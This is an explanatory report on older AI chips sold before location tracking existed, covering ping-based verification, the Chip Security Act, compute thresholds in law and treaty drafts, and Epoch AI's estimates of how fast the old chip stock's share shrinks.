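# Absolute and relative capability thresholds for judging the risk of older AI chips

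## Chips sold before tracking, and two ways to judge their risk

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers developed the GPU design for video games, but it also suits neural networks, which spend most of their running time multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Companies and governments have bought millions of these chips, and hardly any came with a way for the seller or anyone else outside the building to check later where the chip was.

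"Legacy compute" means chips that buyers installed before any rule required location tracking or registration. Governments worry about these chips because advanced AI might help someone build a weapon, strengthen an army or overtake a rival state. One view is that legacy compute matters less each year because new chips shrink its share of the world's computing power. Others hold that it matters more, since better methods let the same chips do more and some harms require only a fixed level of capability.

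### What the chips do, and how to count them

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds a model text or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of connected chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question, and one server with eight chips is enough for many models. A group that could never afford to train a strong model may therefore still be able to run one if the developer released it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

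Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is the usual standard for comparison, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of that peak. At 40 per cent of it, a run of 10^25 FLOP, which was large by 2023 standards, would take one H100 about 800 years, or 10,000 H100s about a month.

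US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. The H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Its speed on 16-bit numbers is half that, but the bit length is double, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful just because its maker quoted the speed for shorter numbers.

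Analysts add up different chip models by converting them into H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its performance relative to one H100. Nvidia's older A100, which can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counts as about a third of an H100. These counts usually use peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory, so they are a rougher guide to inference than to training. For instance, the H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed and TPP as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80 and runs large models faster.

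None of these figures changes as a chip gets older. An H100 that still works in 2035 will still have a TPP of about 15,800. By then, other chips will have changed, and so will the amount of useful work a programmer can get out of each FLOP. The two views of legacy compute disagree about which of those changes to watch.

### How sellers lose sight of them

Chip designers often do not sell to the people who end up using the chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may go from a server maker to a distributor to a reseller before anyone switches it on, with a chance of diversion at every sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on licensing data, intelligence, tips and occasional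 checks abroad. Officials have no reliable way to locate the chips, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its hardware after sale, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs*.

Most legacy chips are probably in commercial data centres whose owners know where they are. Outsiders have no way to confirm this, and smugglers have exploited that gap. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses that such figures are uncertain, because researchers must infer undetected smuggling from the cases that have been detected.

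### Finding a chip by timing its signals

The leading proposal for closing the gap is location verification by signal delay, often called ping-based verification. A trusted computer at a known location, called a "landmark", sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Using several landmarks narrows the area. A cheat can make the chip look further away by adding delay, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. IAPS therefore prefers the method to GPS, which a cheat can fake with about $200 of equipment. IAPS estimates that the method is precise to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, and that a software-only scheme would cost under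 $1 million for several years. However, an owner with a private fibre line can get faster replies than the system expects from ordinary internet traffic, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. CSET's researchers still rated the method above the alternatives. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location verification did.

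Much of what Nvidia would need to add location checks to chips it has already shipped seems to be in place, though someone would still have to set up the landmarks. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the idea to Apple's Find My service and says the aim is to check which country a chip is in, even after a data centre has installed it. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a brief in favour of legislation, argues that a standard firmware update (new low-level software for the chip) should in principle allow Nvidia to locate GPUs it has already exported. It points to a small team that built a working prototype on the H100 in a few weeks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who reads Nvidia's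 own documentation as showing that the necessary key is already inside the processors.

The harder problem is that location checks depend on the owner's cooperation. When Nvidia first demonstrated its location software, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as an optional update that customers could install, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. A chip also can't reply to a check if its owner keeps it off the internet. IAPS treats a missing reply as a useful clue in itself, but it is only a clue if somebody has a list of the chips that should reply. For chips that changed hands three or four times before anyone kept such a list, a missing reply might equally mean that the server was scrapped or that a cautious administrator kept it offline.

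Nvidia's current software, Fleet Intelligence, is also more limited on older chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that only the newer two get cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine. The A100's generation is not listed. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about a quarter of Tavenner's estimate of the number smuggled into China over two years.

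Knowing the exact location of a chip, whether new or old, would not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some kind of location check. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it that month as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could check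 chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

No separate floor vote seems to have followed the committee vote. Supporters turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) noted that the House's version of that bill had no comparable chip provisions as of 23 November. In early December, however, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported from unnamed sources that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the final text, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed,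 had given it. At that point the measure was not yet law, but it had good prospects.

The Chip Security Act would have little effect on legacy compute. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and applies it to covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If that wording survives, the requirement won't cover a chip that was installed in Malaysia in 2024 and has never been moved or sold, or any chip that stays in the United States. The legacy stock is also still growing, because chips that leave the factory before the rule starts will join it. Commerce may choose periodic inspections over pings, so even a covered chip need not carry tracking software. The bill's supporters at the Center for AI Safety stress that it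 cannot be read as requiring a kill switch, so a chip that turned up in the wrong country would keep working until someone seized it.

### Two yardsticks for old chips

A government has little prospect of tracking the chips already sold, so it has to decide how much to worry about them. The answer depends largely on whether it uses an absolute or a relative threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of computing power or capability at which a risk begins, regardless of what anyone else has. A relative threshold is a set distance from a rival or from the frontier, meaning the most capable models or the largest computing resources of the day, and it moves as they move. The capability of old chips may be growing, but more slowly than the frontier, so they could cross an absolute threshold in the same year that they fall below a relative one.

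The strongest version of the relative argument holds that computing power is mostly useful in competition. Suppose a group holds a tenth of the world's computing power in legacy chips, and the world total doubles every year. Five years later the group holds about 0.3 per cent. It can no longer train anything near the frontier, and whatever it does build faces defenders with far better models, who have had years to find the weaknesses it hopes to exploit. Better algorithms do not close the gap, because its rivals can use them too, on far more chips. On this account, a rule that covers only new chips eventually covers nearly all computing power without anyone having to find the old ones, and money spent on finding them would do more good at the frontier. Tavenner uses relative terms when she describes the 450,000 smuggled chips as equivalent to one to two cutting-edge AI supercomputers "as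 of early 2026". The date matters because in a few years the same chips will equal only a fraction of one such machine.

The absolute argument is that a person trying to make a pathogen needs only a good enough model, not the best one. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 32 times more computing than a group's old chips can supply, and that researchers halve the requirement every year. After five years the old chips suffice, and the danger is no smaller because the group's share of world computing has fallen to 0.3 per cent. The group may not even have to train the model, if someone else has released a capable enough one with open weights. People with something to hide would also choose untracked chips, so the old stock could attract the worst users just as it becomes adequate. IAPS refers to a fixed threshold of this kind when it suggests using location data to detect large clusters.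 The threshold comes from the US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which required reports on any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s. About 100,000 H100s reach that level at 16-bit speed, and they will still reach it in later years. Strictly, though, the absolute argument calls for a computing threshold that falls over time, because a fixed capability needs less computing as algorithms improve.

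## Theory: when a fixed level matters and when a gap matters

People disagree about what improving algorithms and a moving frontier mean for a group whose own chips never change, though few dispute the two trends themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, studied a closely related problem, in which the group's spending never changes. A peer-reviewed version by Pilz and colleagues appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025.

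### From dollars to capability

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on training a model. The hardware on sale at the time determines how many operations the money buys, so the compute budget b equals f_h(i), where f_h stands for hardware price performance. The training methods of the time determine how good a model comes out of b operations, so its performance p equals f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Putting the two steps together gives:

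p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over the years. The price performance of AI chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021, so the same money bought more operations. Better methods also got more out of each operation.

"Performance" here means a score that developers measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving a coding problem. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability can appear quite abruptly once performance passes some level, which is why it makes sense to talk about thresholds.

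Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more people reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance. Large developers get the same discount as small ones, so the fall in ImageNet costs doesn't show that small developers are catching up.

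Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of developer, each on a constant budget. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a company that builds AI tools into its products, invest significantly but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. Any of them would gain a "Capability X" if their models passed a certain level of performance. At time 0 nobody can reach that level. The large investors reach it at time 1 and the secondary actors at time 2, and by time 3 even an individual can afford to train a model with Capability X. Heim and Pilz's shorter account, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investors reach at time 2, when the secondary actors reach X. Heim and Pilz call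 the interval between the leaders' discovery of a capability and its spread to everyone else the "critical period", because governments and companies have only that long to prepare.

The laggards never catch up, but they still reach Capability X. Both sides of the argument about legacy compute can therefore cite the same diagram.

A performance ceiling is one of several things that could change the result. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has made almost no difference. Once the leaders are close to a ceiling, better efficiency barely helps them, while smaller developers keep improving and the gap closes. The ceiling can also be practical. A content filter that already detects most harmful phrases gains little from using a better language model. Pilz and colleagues cite work suggesting that most AI applications are still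 far from any technical limit, but a particular misuse could have a ceiling even if AI in general does not. For example, if a weaker model's instructions for making a poison already work, a stronger model adds little.

In zero-sum competition, the gap between rivals matters more than their absolute level. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster firm can take profits that its slower rivals then miss, and in court a lawyer's argument only has to beat the other side's. When all the value comes from beating an opponent, a small lead can bring most of the reward, and a laggard who improves in absolute terms may gain nothing.

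The assumption of constant budgets is also false for the leaders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A leader whose budget grows like this gains from the extra money as well as from better efficiency, so its lead widens.

Pilz and colleagues relax two further assumptions that matter for old chips. The first is that everyone gets the same efficiency gains at the same time. Leading developers have become secretive, so groups outside those companies may get the best methods late. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. The second assumption is that each group uses only the models it trains itself, when it might instead run an open-weight or stolen model. Secrecy might delay the owners of old chips by a year or two,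 but an open release could give them a capability many years sooner.

### Fixed chips instead of a fixed budget

Each year, a developer with a constant budget can buy more operations, and better algorithms get more out of each one. A group that relies on chips it already has gains only from the algorithms. Its compute budget is the number of chips, times their speed, times how long they run, and newer chips don't change that. For legacy compute, hardware price performance therefore drops out of the equation, which leaves p = f_a(b) with b constant.

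Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and price performance keeps doubling every two years (about 1.4 times a year), effective compute grows threefold a year for the old chips and about 4.2-fold for the developer with a constant budget. After five years, the developer has pulled ahead by a factor of 5.7.

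In practice b can grow a little, because the group can train for longer or buy more used chips as their price falls. It will also lose some chips to breakdowns. But none of these changes compounds year after year the way improvements in algorithms do.

### A thousand H100s

An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second. Suppose a group runs 1,000 of them for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to 1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count it as close to the state of the art in August 2025.

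Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6.5 times what the group can manage. The group would fall well short of GPT-4 using the same methods, but better methods need fewer operations for the same result, so its effective compute reaches GPT-4's once efficiency has improved 6.5-fold. This takes 1.7 years if efficiency triples every year (the logarithm of 6.5 divided by the logarithm of 3) and 1.0 year if it rises sixfold every year, though both rates are assumptions at this point. The years count from GPT-4's methods, which date from March 2023 at the latest, so at either rate the group could have matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is a rough check on this, because it was trained with a compute budget the same size as the group's and was still competitive more than two years after GPT-4 came out.

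Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models. If the rate is five, frontier developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year at the lower efficiency rate and 30-fold at the higher one, because they use the better algorithms too. The table gives effective compute as a multiple of GPT-4's.

| Years since GPT-4's methods | 1,000 H100s (efficiency ×3 a year) | Frontier (×3) | 1,000 H100s (efficiency ×6 a year) | Frontier (×6) | Frontier's lead over the 1,000 H100s |
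|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 6.5 times |
| 1 | 0.46 | 15 | 0.92 | 30 | 33 times |
| 2 | 1.4 | 225 | 5.5 | 900 | 163 times |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3,375 | 33 | 27,000 | 813 times |

The lead in the last column is the same at both efficiency rates, because any gain that everyone shares cancels out.

The lead also grows when measured in time. At the lower rate, the 1,000 H100s match the frontier of year 0 after 1.7 years, that of year 1 after 4.2 years (3.2 years behind), and that of year 2 after 6.6 years (4.6 years behind). At the higher rate, they are 1.9 years behind the frontier of year 1 and 2.8 years behind that of year 2. Defenders therefore get a longer critical period for each new capability, as long as the leaders keep expanding and nobody releases the weights. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders can keep up exponential growth only for a limited time. When it stops,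 the group's lag will stop growing.

These figures are rough. Effective compute treats a threefold gain in efficiency as equal to three times the chips, and an 813-fold lead in computing gives a smaller lead in usefulness because returns to extra computing diminish. Training time also matters. Even with no algorithmic progress, the group's 1,000 chips could complete GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations in about 585 days.

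### How harm depends on capability

Whether the group's rising capability or its falling relative position deserves attention depends on the harm in question.

**Harm at a fixed level.** Some harms become possible once an attacker has a certain capability, regardless of what others have. Designing a toxic agent may be one of them. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If the capability takes a model as good as GPT-4, the group in the example reaches it after 1.0 or 1.7 years. The frontier is by then 35 or 100 times ahead, but that lead doesn't matter for this kind of harm. After that, the number of groups with the capability keeps rising as the access effect brings in holders of 500 chips, then 100.

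The level could also be very low. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, who warn that similar specialised tools could play a crucial role in the development of bioweapons. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs 10^20 FLOP in about three days. One old chip is enough for such a capability, so it hardly matters how fast algorithms improve or how many more chips a group has.

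When a harm becomes possible at a fixed level of capability, it calls for an absolute threshold, which is most naturally expressed in terms of capability. A threshold in FLOP has to fall quickly to keep matching the same capability. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later.

**Harm in a contest.** When two rivals fight over the same prize, each cares about the other's strength. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which calculates each side's chance of winning from both sides' efforts. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), which is about contests over several battlefields, includes a simple version called the lottery form. In it, a side with strength x facing a side with strength y wins with probability x/(x + y).

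If strength equals effective compute, the owner of the 1,000 H100s starts with a 13 per cent chance of winning against the frontier, which falls to 3 per cent after one year, 0.6 per cent after two and 0.1 per cent after three. The owner's effective compute rises 27-fold or 216-fold over those three years, depending on the efficiency rate, but this growth makes no difference to the odds. The relative argument is most convincing in this kind of contest, where the old chips do become negligible.

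This result, however, depends on how strength grows with computing. The general formula for the chance of winning is f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), where f can be any continuous function that rises with effort. If returns diminish so that strength is the square root of effective compute, the weaker side's chance falls much more slowly, from 28 per cent at the start to about 3 per cent after three years. If strength has a ceiling, the weaker side's chance can even rise. One example is f(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is measured in multiples of GPT-4's compute and strength can approach 1 but never reach it. With efficiency tripling every year, the 1,000 H100s start with a 21 per cent chance of winning and have a 45 per cent chance after three years, although the frontier's lead in computing has grown from 6.5 times to 813 times. A relative threshold therefore suits a contest only while additional capability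 still brings an advantage.

In some contests, each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between their strengths rather than the ratio. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) traces this difference form to the economist Jack Hirshleifer and gives the best-known example, e^x/(e^x + e^y). A side with strength 1 against 3 wins 12 per cent of the time. If both double their strength, to 2 and 6, the weaker side's chance drops below 2 per cent, whereas in the lottery form it stays at 25 per cent. But if a side's strength is the natural logarithm of its computing power, which is one way to model diminishing returns, then e^x equals its computing power and the difference form becomes the lottery form, with computing power in place of strength. So someone who believes that strength rises with the logarithm of computing power, and that the gap in strength decides the contest, should still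 watch the ratio of computing power.

The identity of the rival also matters. A relative threshold usually means distance from the frontier, but a government with 1,000 old H100s may be facing a neighbour with 100. In the lottery form, the government wins 91 per cent of the time, and frontier data centres elsewhere don't affect those odds unless their owners take a side.

Defenders can make some harms harder to cause. In cybersecurity, for example, the capability an attacker needs depends on how well the targets protect themselves. A model that could break into most networks one year may fail the next because the holes have been patched. The threshold is still a level of capability, as it is with a toxic agent, but it rises as defenders improve.

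Suppose attackers using the 1,000 H100s would have to match GPT-4 to break into a typical network today, and that the chips' effective compute triples every year. If the defences never improve, the attackers succeed after 1.7 years. If the required level doubles every year, they succeed after 4.6 years. If it at least triples, they never do. But if faster algorithmic progress makes effective compute grow sixfold a year, it takes the attackers 2.7 years to overtake even defences that triple every year. A relative threshold suits this kind of harm, but it should be measured from the protection people have installed rather than from the frontier, because the best model in the world does not protect a hospital that never updates its software. Pilz and colleagues warn that large developers may not build defensive tools unprompted, so governments may have to pay for them, and that some tools would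 need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a theoretical study of the arms race in AI cyberattack and defence, measures who has the advantage with a ratio R, the insecurity added by one more unit of attacking AI divided by the insecurity removed by one more unit of defensive AI. When R is below 1, defenders get more from each unit. R can change during the race because attacking AI also makes defenders' existing tools less effective, which adds more to R the more defenders rely on those tools. But R compares equal units of investment, and holders of old chips have far fewer units than the large companies, so even an R somewhat above 1 need not give them the advantage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar threshold for finance, which depends on how fast defenders can prevent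 attacks relative to how fast new capability creates places to attack.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always keep up, even where it should eventually win. They expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure before other AI systems have finished hardening it. If they are right, this kind of harm has, in effect, a fixed capability threshold during that period, which is when old chips are most dangerous.

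### Where lawmakers draw the line

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so lawmakers mostly use training compute as a stand-in for danger. They can keep the compute threshold fixed, set it relative to frontier models, or lower it as algorithms improve.

The US states that have legislated so far chose a fixed threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law also has a separate category for large frontier developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed a revised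 Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to the Californian law. The act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is absolute in training compute but not in capability. The 1,000 H100s would need to run continuously for eight years to reach it, so in practice their owner will never come under either law. Yet if efficiency triples every year, then 3.2 years after the threshold was set, the same chips could take 90 days to train a model as capable as one that originally took 10^26 FLOP. At the sixfold rate, this would be possible after 1.9 years. The model would have whatever dangers led lawmakers to choose 10^26, but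 it would not legally be a frontier model.

California's legislators seem to have anticipated this. AGORA's *California SB 53*, a copy of the law, includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. But the legislators also made the law harder to adjust. An earlier draft let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and they removed that power, among other things, to meet opponents' concerns (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). SB 1047, the broader Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been more flexible. Its initial thresholds were 10^26 FLOP and a training cost of $100 million, but from 2027 a new Frontier Model Division would have set the computing threshold, according to the same committee's analysis of that bill.

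A fixed threshold also covers more models as the frontier moves past it. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train the models they release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. The European Union's AI Act applies its stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP. In the median of 1,000 simulations, 165 models exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, up from 23 at the end of 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 models, with an interval of 45 to 148. When they applied the method to 2020 to 2023, the real counts always fell inside their intervals, though often near one end. They warn that their medians are probably too low because the database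 they used lists only notable models.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold tied to the frontier, which covers any model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Their figures for fixed thresholds are running totals, whose medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP and 34 above 10^26 in 2028 alone. A regulator with a fixed staff would prefer the frontier-tied threshold because it covers fewer new models each year. But Kumar and Manning say the choice also depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its compute relative to the frontier.

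That condition is decisive for legacy compute. In the worked example, the 1,000 H100s start 6.5 times behind the frontier, so a rule that covers anything within a factor of ten of the frontier applies to them at first. Because the frontier grows fivefold a year, they fall outside the rule after about three months and never return, however capable their models become. That makes sense if the regulator is worried about who will win a race between the leading developers, but not if the worry is a toxic agent, because the rule stops applying to the group more than a year before the group could match GPT-4 at the lower efficiency rate.

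The remaining option is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Several proposed treaties would do this by periodic review. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a draft by Miotti and Wasil under which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. A much more detailed draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they believe would probably lead to human extinction. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. For models that already exist, it would ban further training above 10^23, since many of their weights are public and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses. The 90-day run on 1,000 H100s would be illegal under this agreement, because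 it would pass the 10^24 threshold after 29 days.

The draft has no automatic schedule for lowering the lines. A technical body would propose changes, and its director could impose an urgent one immediately, but only for 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. This discretion has some advantages over a formula, because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A formula would also need a reliable estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If the regulator assumes that efficiency triples every year and it instead rises sixfold every year, the line will be eight times too high after three years.

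Lowering the threshold is the right response to a harm with a fixed level, but it soon becomes impractical. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and fell threefold every year would be 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028, and would cover more models than the 165 that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25. The number of chips that a group needs also falls. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, that limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year to maintain the same protection, fewer than two after the second and less than one after the third. Scher and colleagues accept this arithmetic and conclude that the agreement must also restrict research into better algorithms, since otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. This would ask a lot of governments, and Scher and colleagues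 say that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

They also answer the relative argument that new chips will soon reduce the existing stock to a small share of the total. They reply that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as from their share. Their draft would therefore give governments 120 days to find every existing cluster above the limit and bring it into a monitored facility. They expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

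## Counts of chips: how fast the old stock's share shrinks

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so estimates of the world's stock are based mainly on their financial accounts. The most complete estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Its figures support the claim that old chips' share of the stock shrinks quickly, although a generation's share can fall sharply while the computing power it provides stays the same.

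### Estimating the stock from revenue

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the H100 and H200, the main chips of the Hopper generation, revenue comes to about $126 billion up to October 2025, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, close to Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15 per cent below his.

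Other companies disclose less. Google designs its own chips, TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and works out a chip price from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips from data-centre evidence, but a month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The database counts chips once they are ready to install, even if they have not been switched on, and does not subtract retired chips.

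In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put them at about 20 million by the end of 2025. Most of the difference seems to come from the totals covering different dates, because the May report also gives about 16 million by the third quarter of 2025. About 16 million were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

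The stock tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI has since found that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On that trend, buyers will add about 33 million in 2026, and the stock will end the year at about 53 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate that gives nearly the same year-end stock. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the capacity of 2 million H100s, half that of Nvidia's 4 million Hopper chips.

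### The Hopper generation's share

Those 4 million Hopper chips count as roughly one H100-equivalent each, so they made up about 27 per cent of the 15 million. The faster the total stock grows, the faster that share falls. Epoch AI estimated that the stock of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. It later estimated 3.3 times a year for all major designers since 2022, a period that includes the buying surge after ChatGPT's release. The newest rate is 2.6 times a year.

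| Years after October 2025 | Hopper share if the stock grows 2.3× a year | 2.6× a year | 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

The table leaves out the Hopper chips that Nvidia sold after October 2025, but the H100 had already fallen below 10 per cent of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

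A bigger doubt is whether the growth will last. Epoch AI warns in its May report that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion and can't keep growing at this pace unless AI transforms the economy. If spending levels off and buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents every year from 2026 onwards, the Hopper share falls to 3.3 per cent at the end of 2028 and 2.1 per cent at the end of 2030. The share still becomes very small, but about two years later than at the slowest rate in the table.

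Old chips' share of capacity is shrinking even faster for some kinds of inference. Epoch AI's November 2026 analysis found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through many steps on its own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued, the Hopper share of this capacity would fall almost 100-fold in three years, compared with about 18-fold for arithmetic. Counts of H100-equivalents miss part of the growth in agentic capacity because they don't measure memory or the links between chips.

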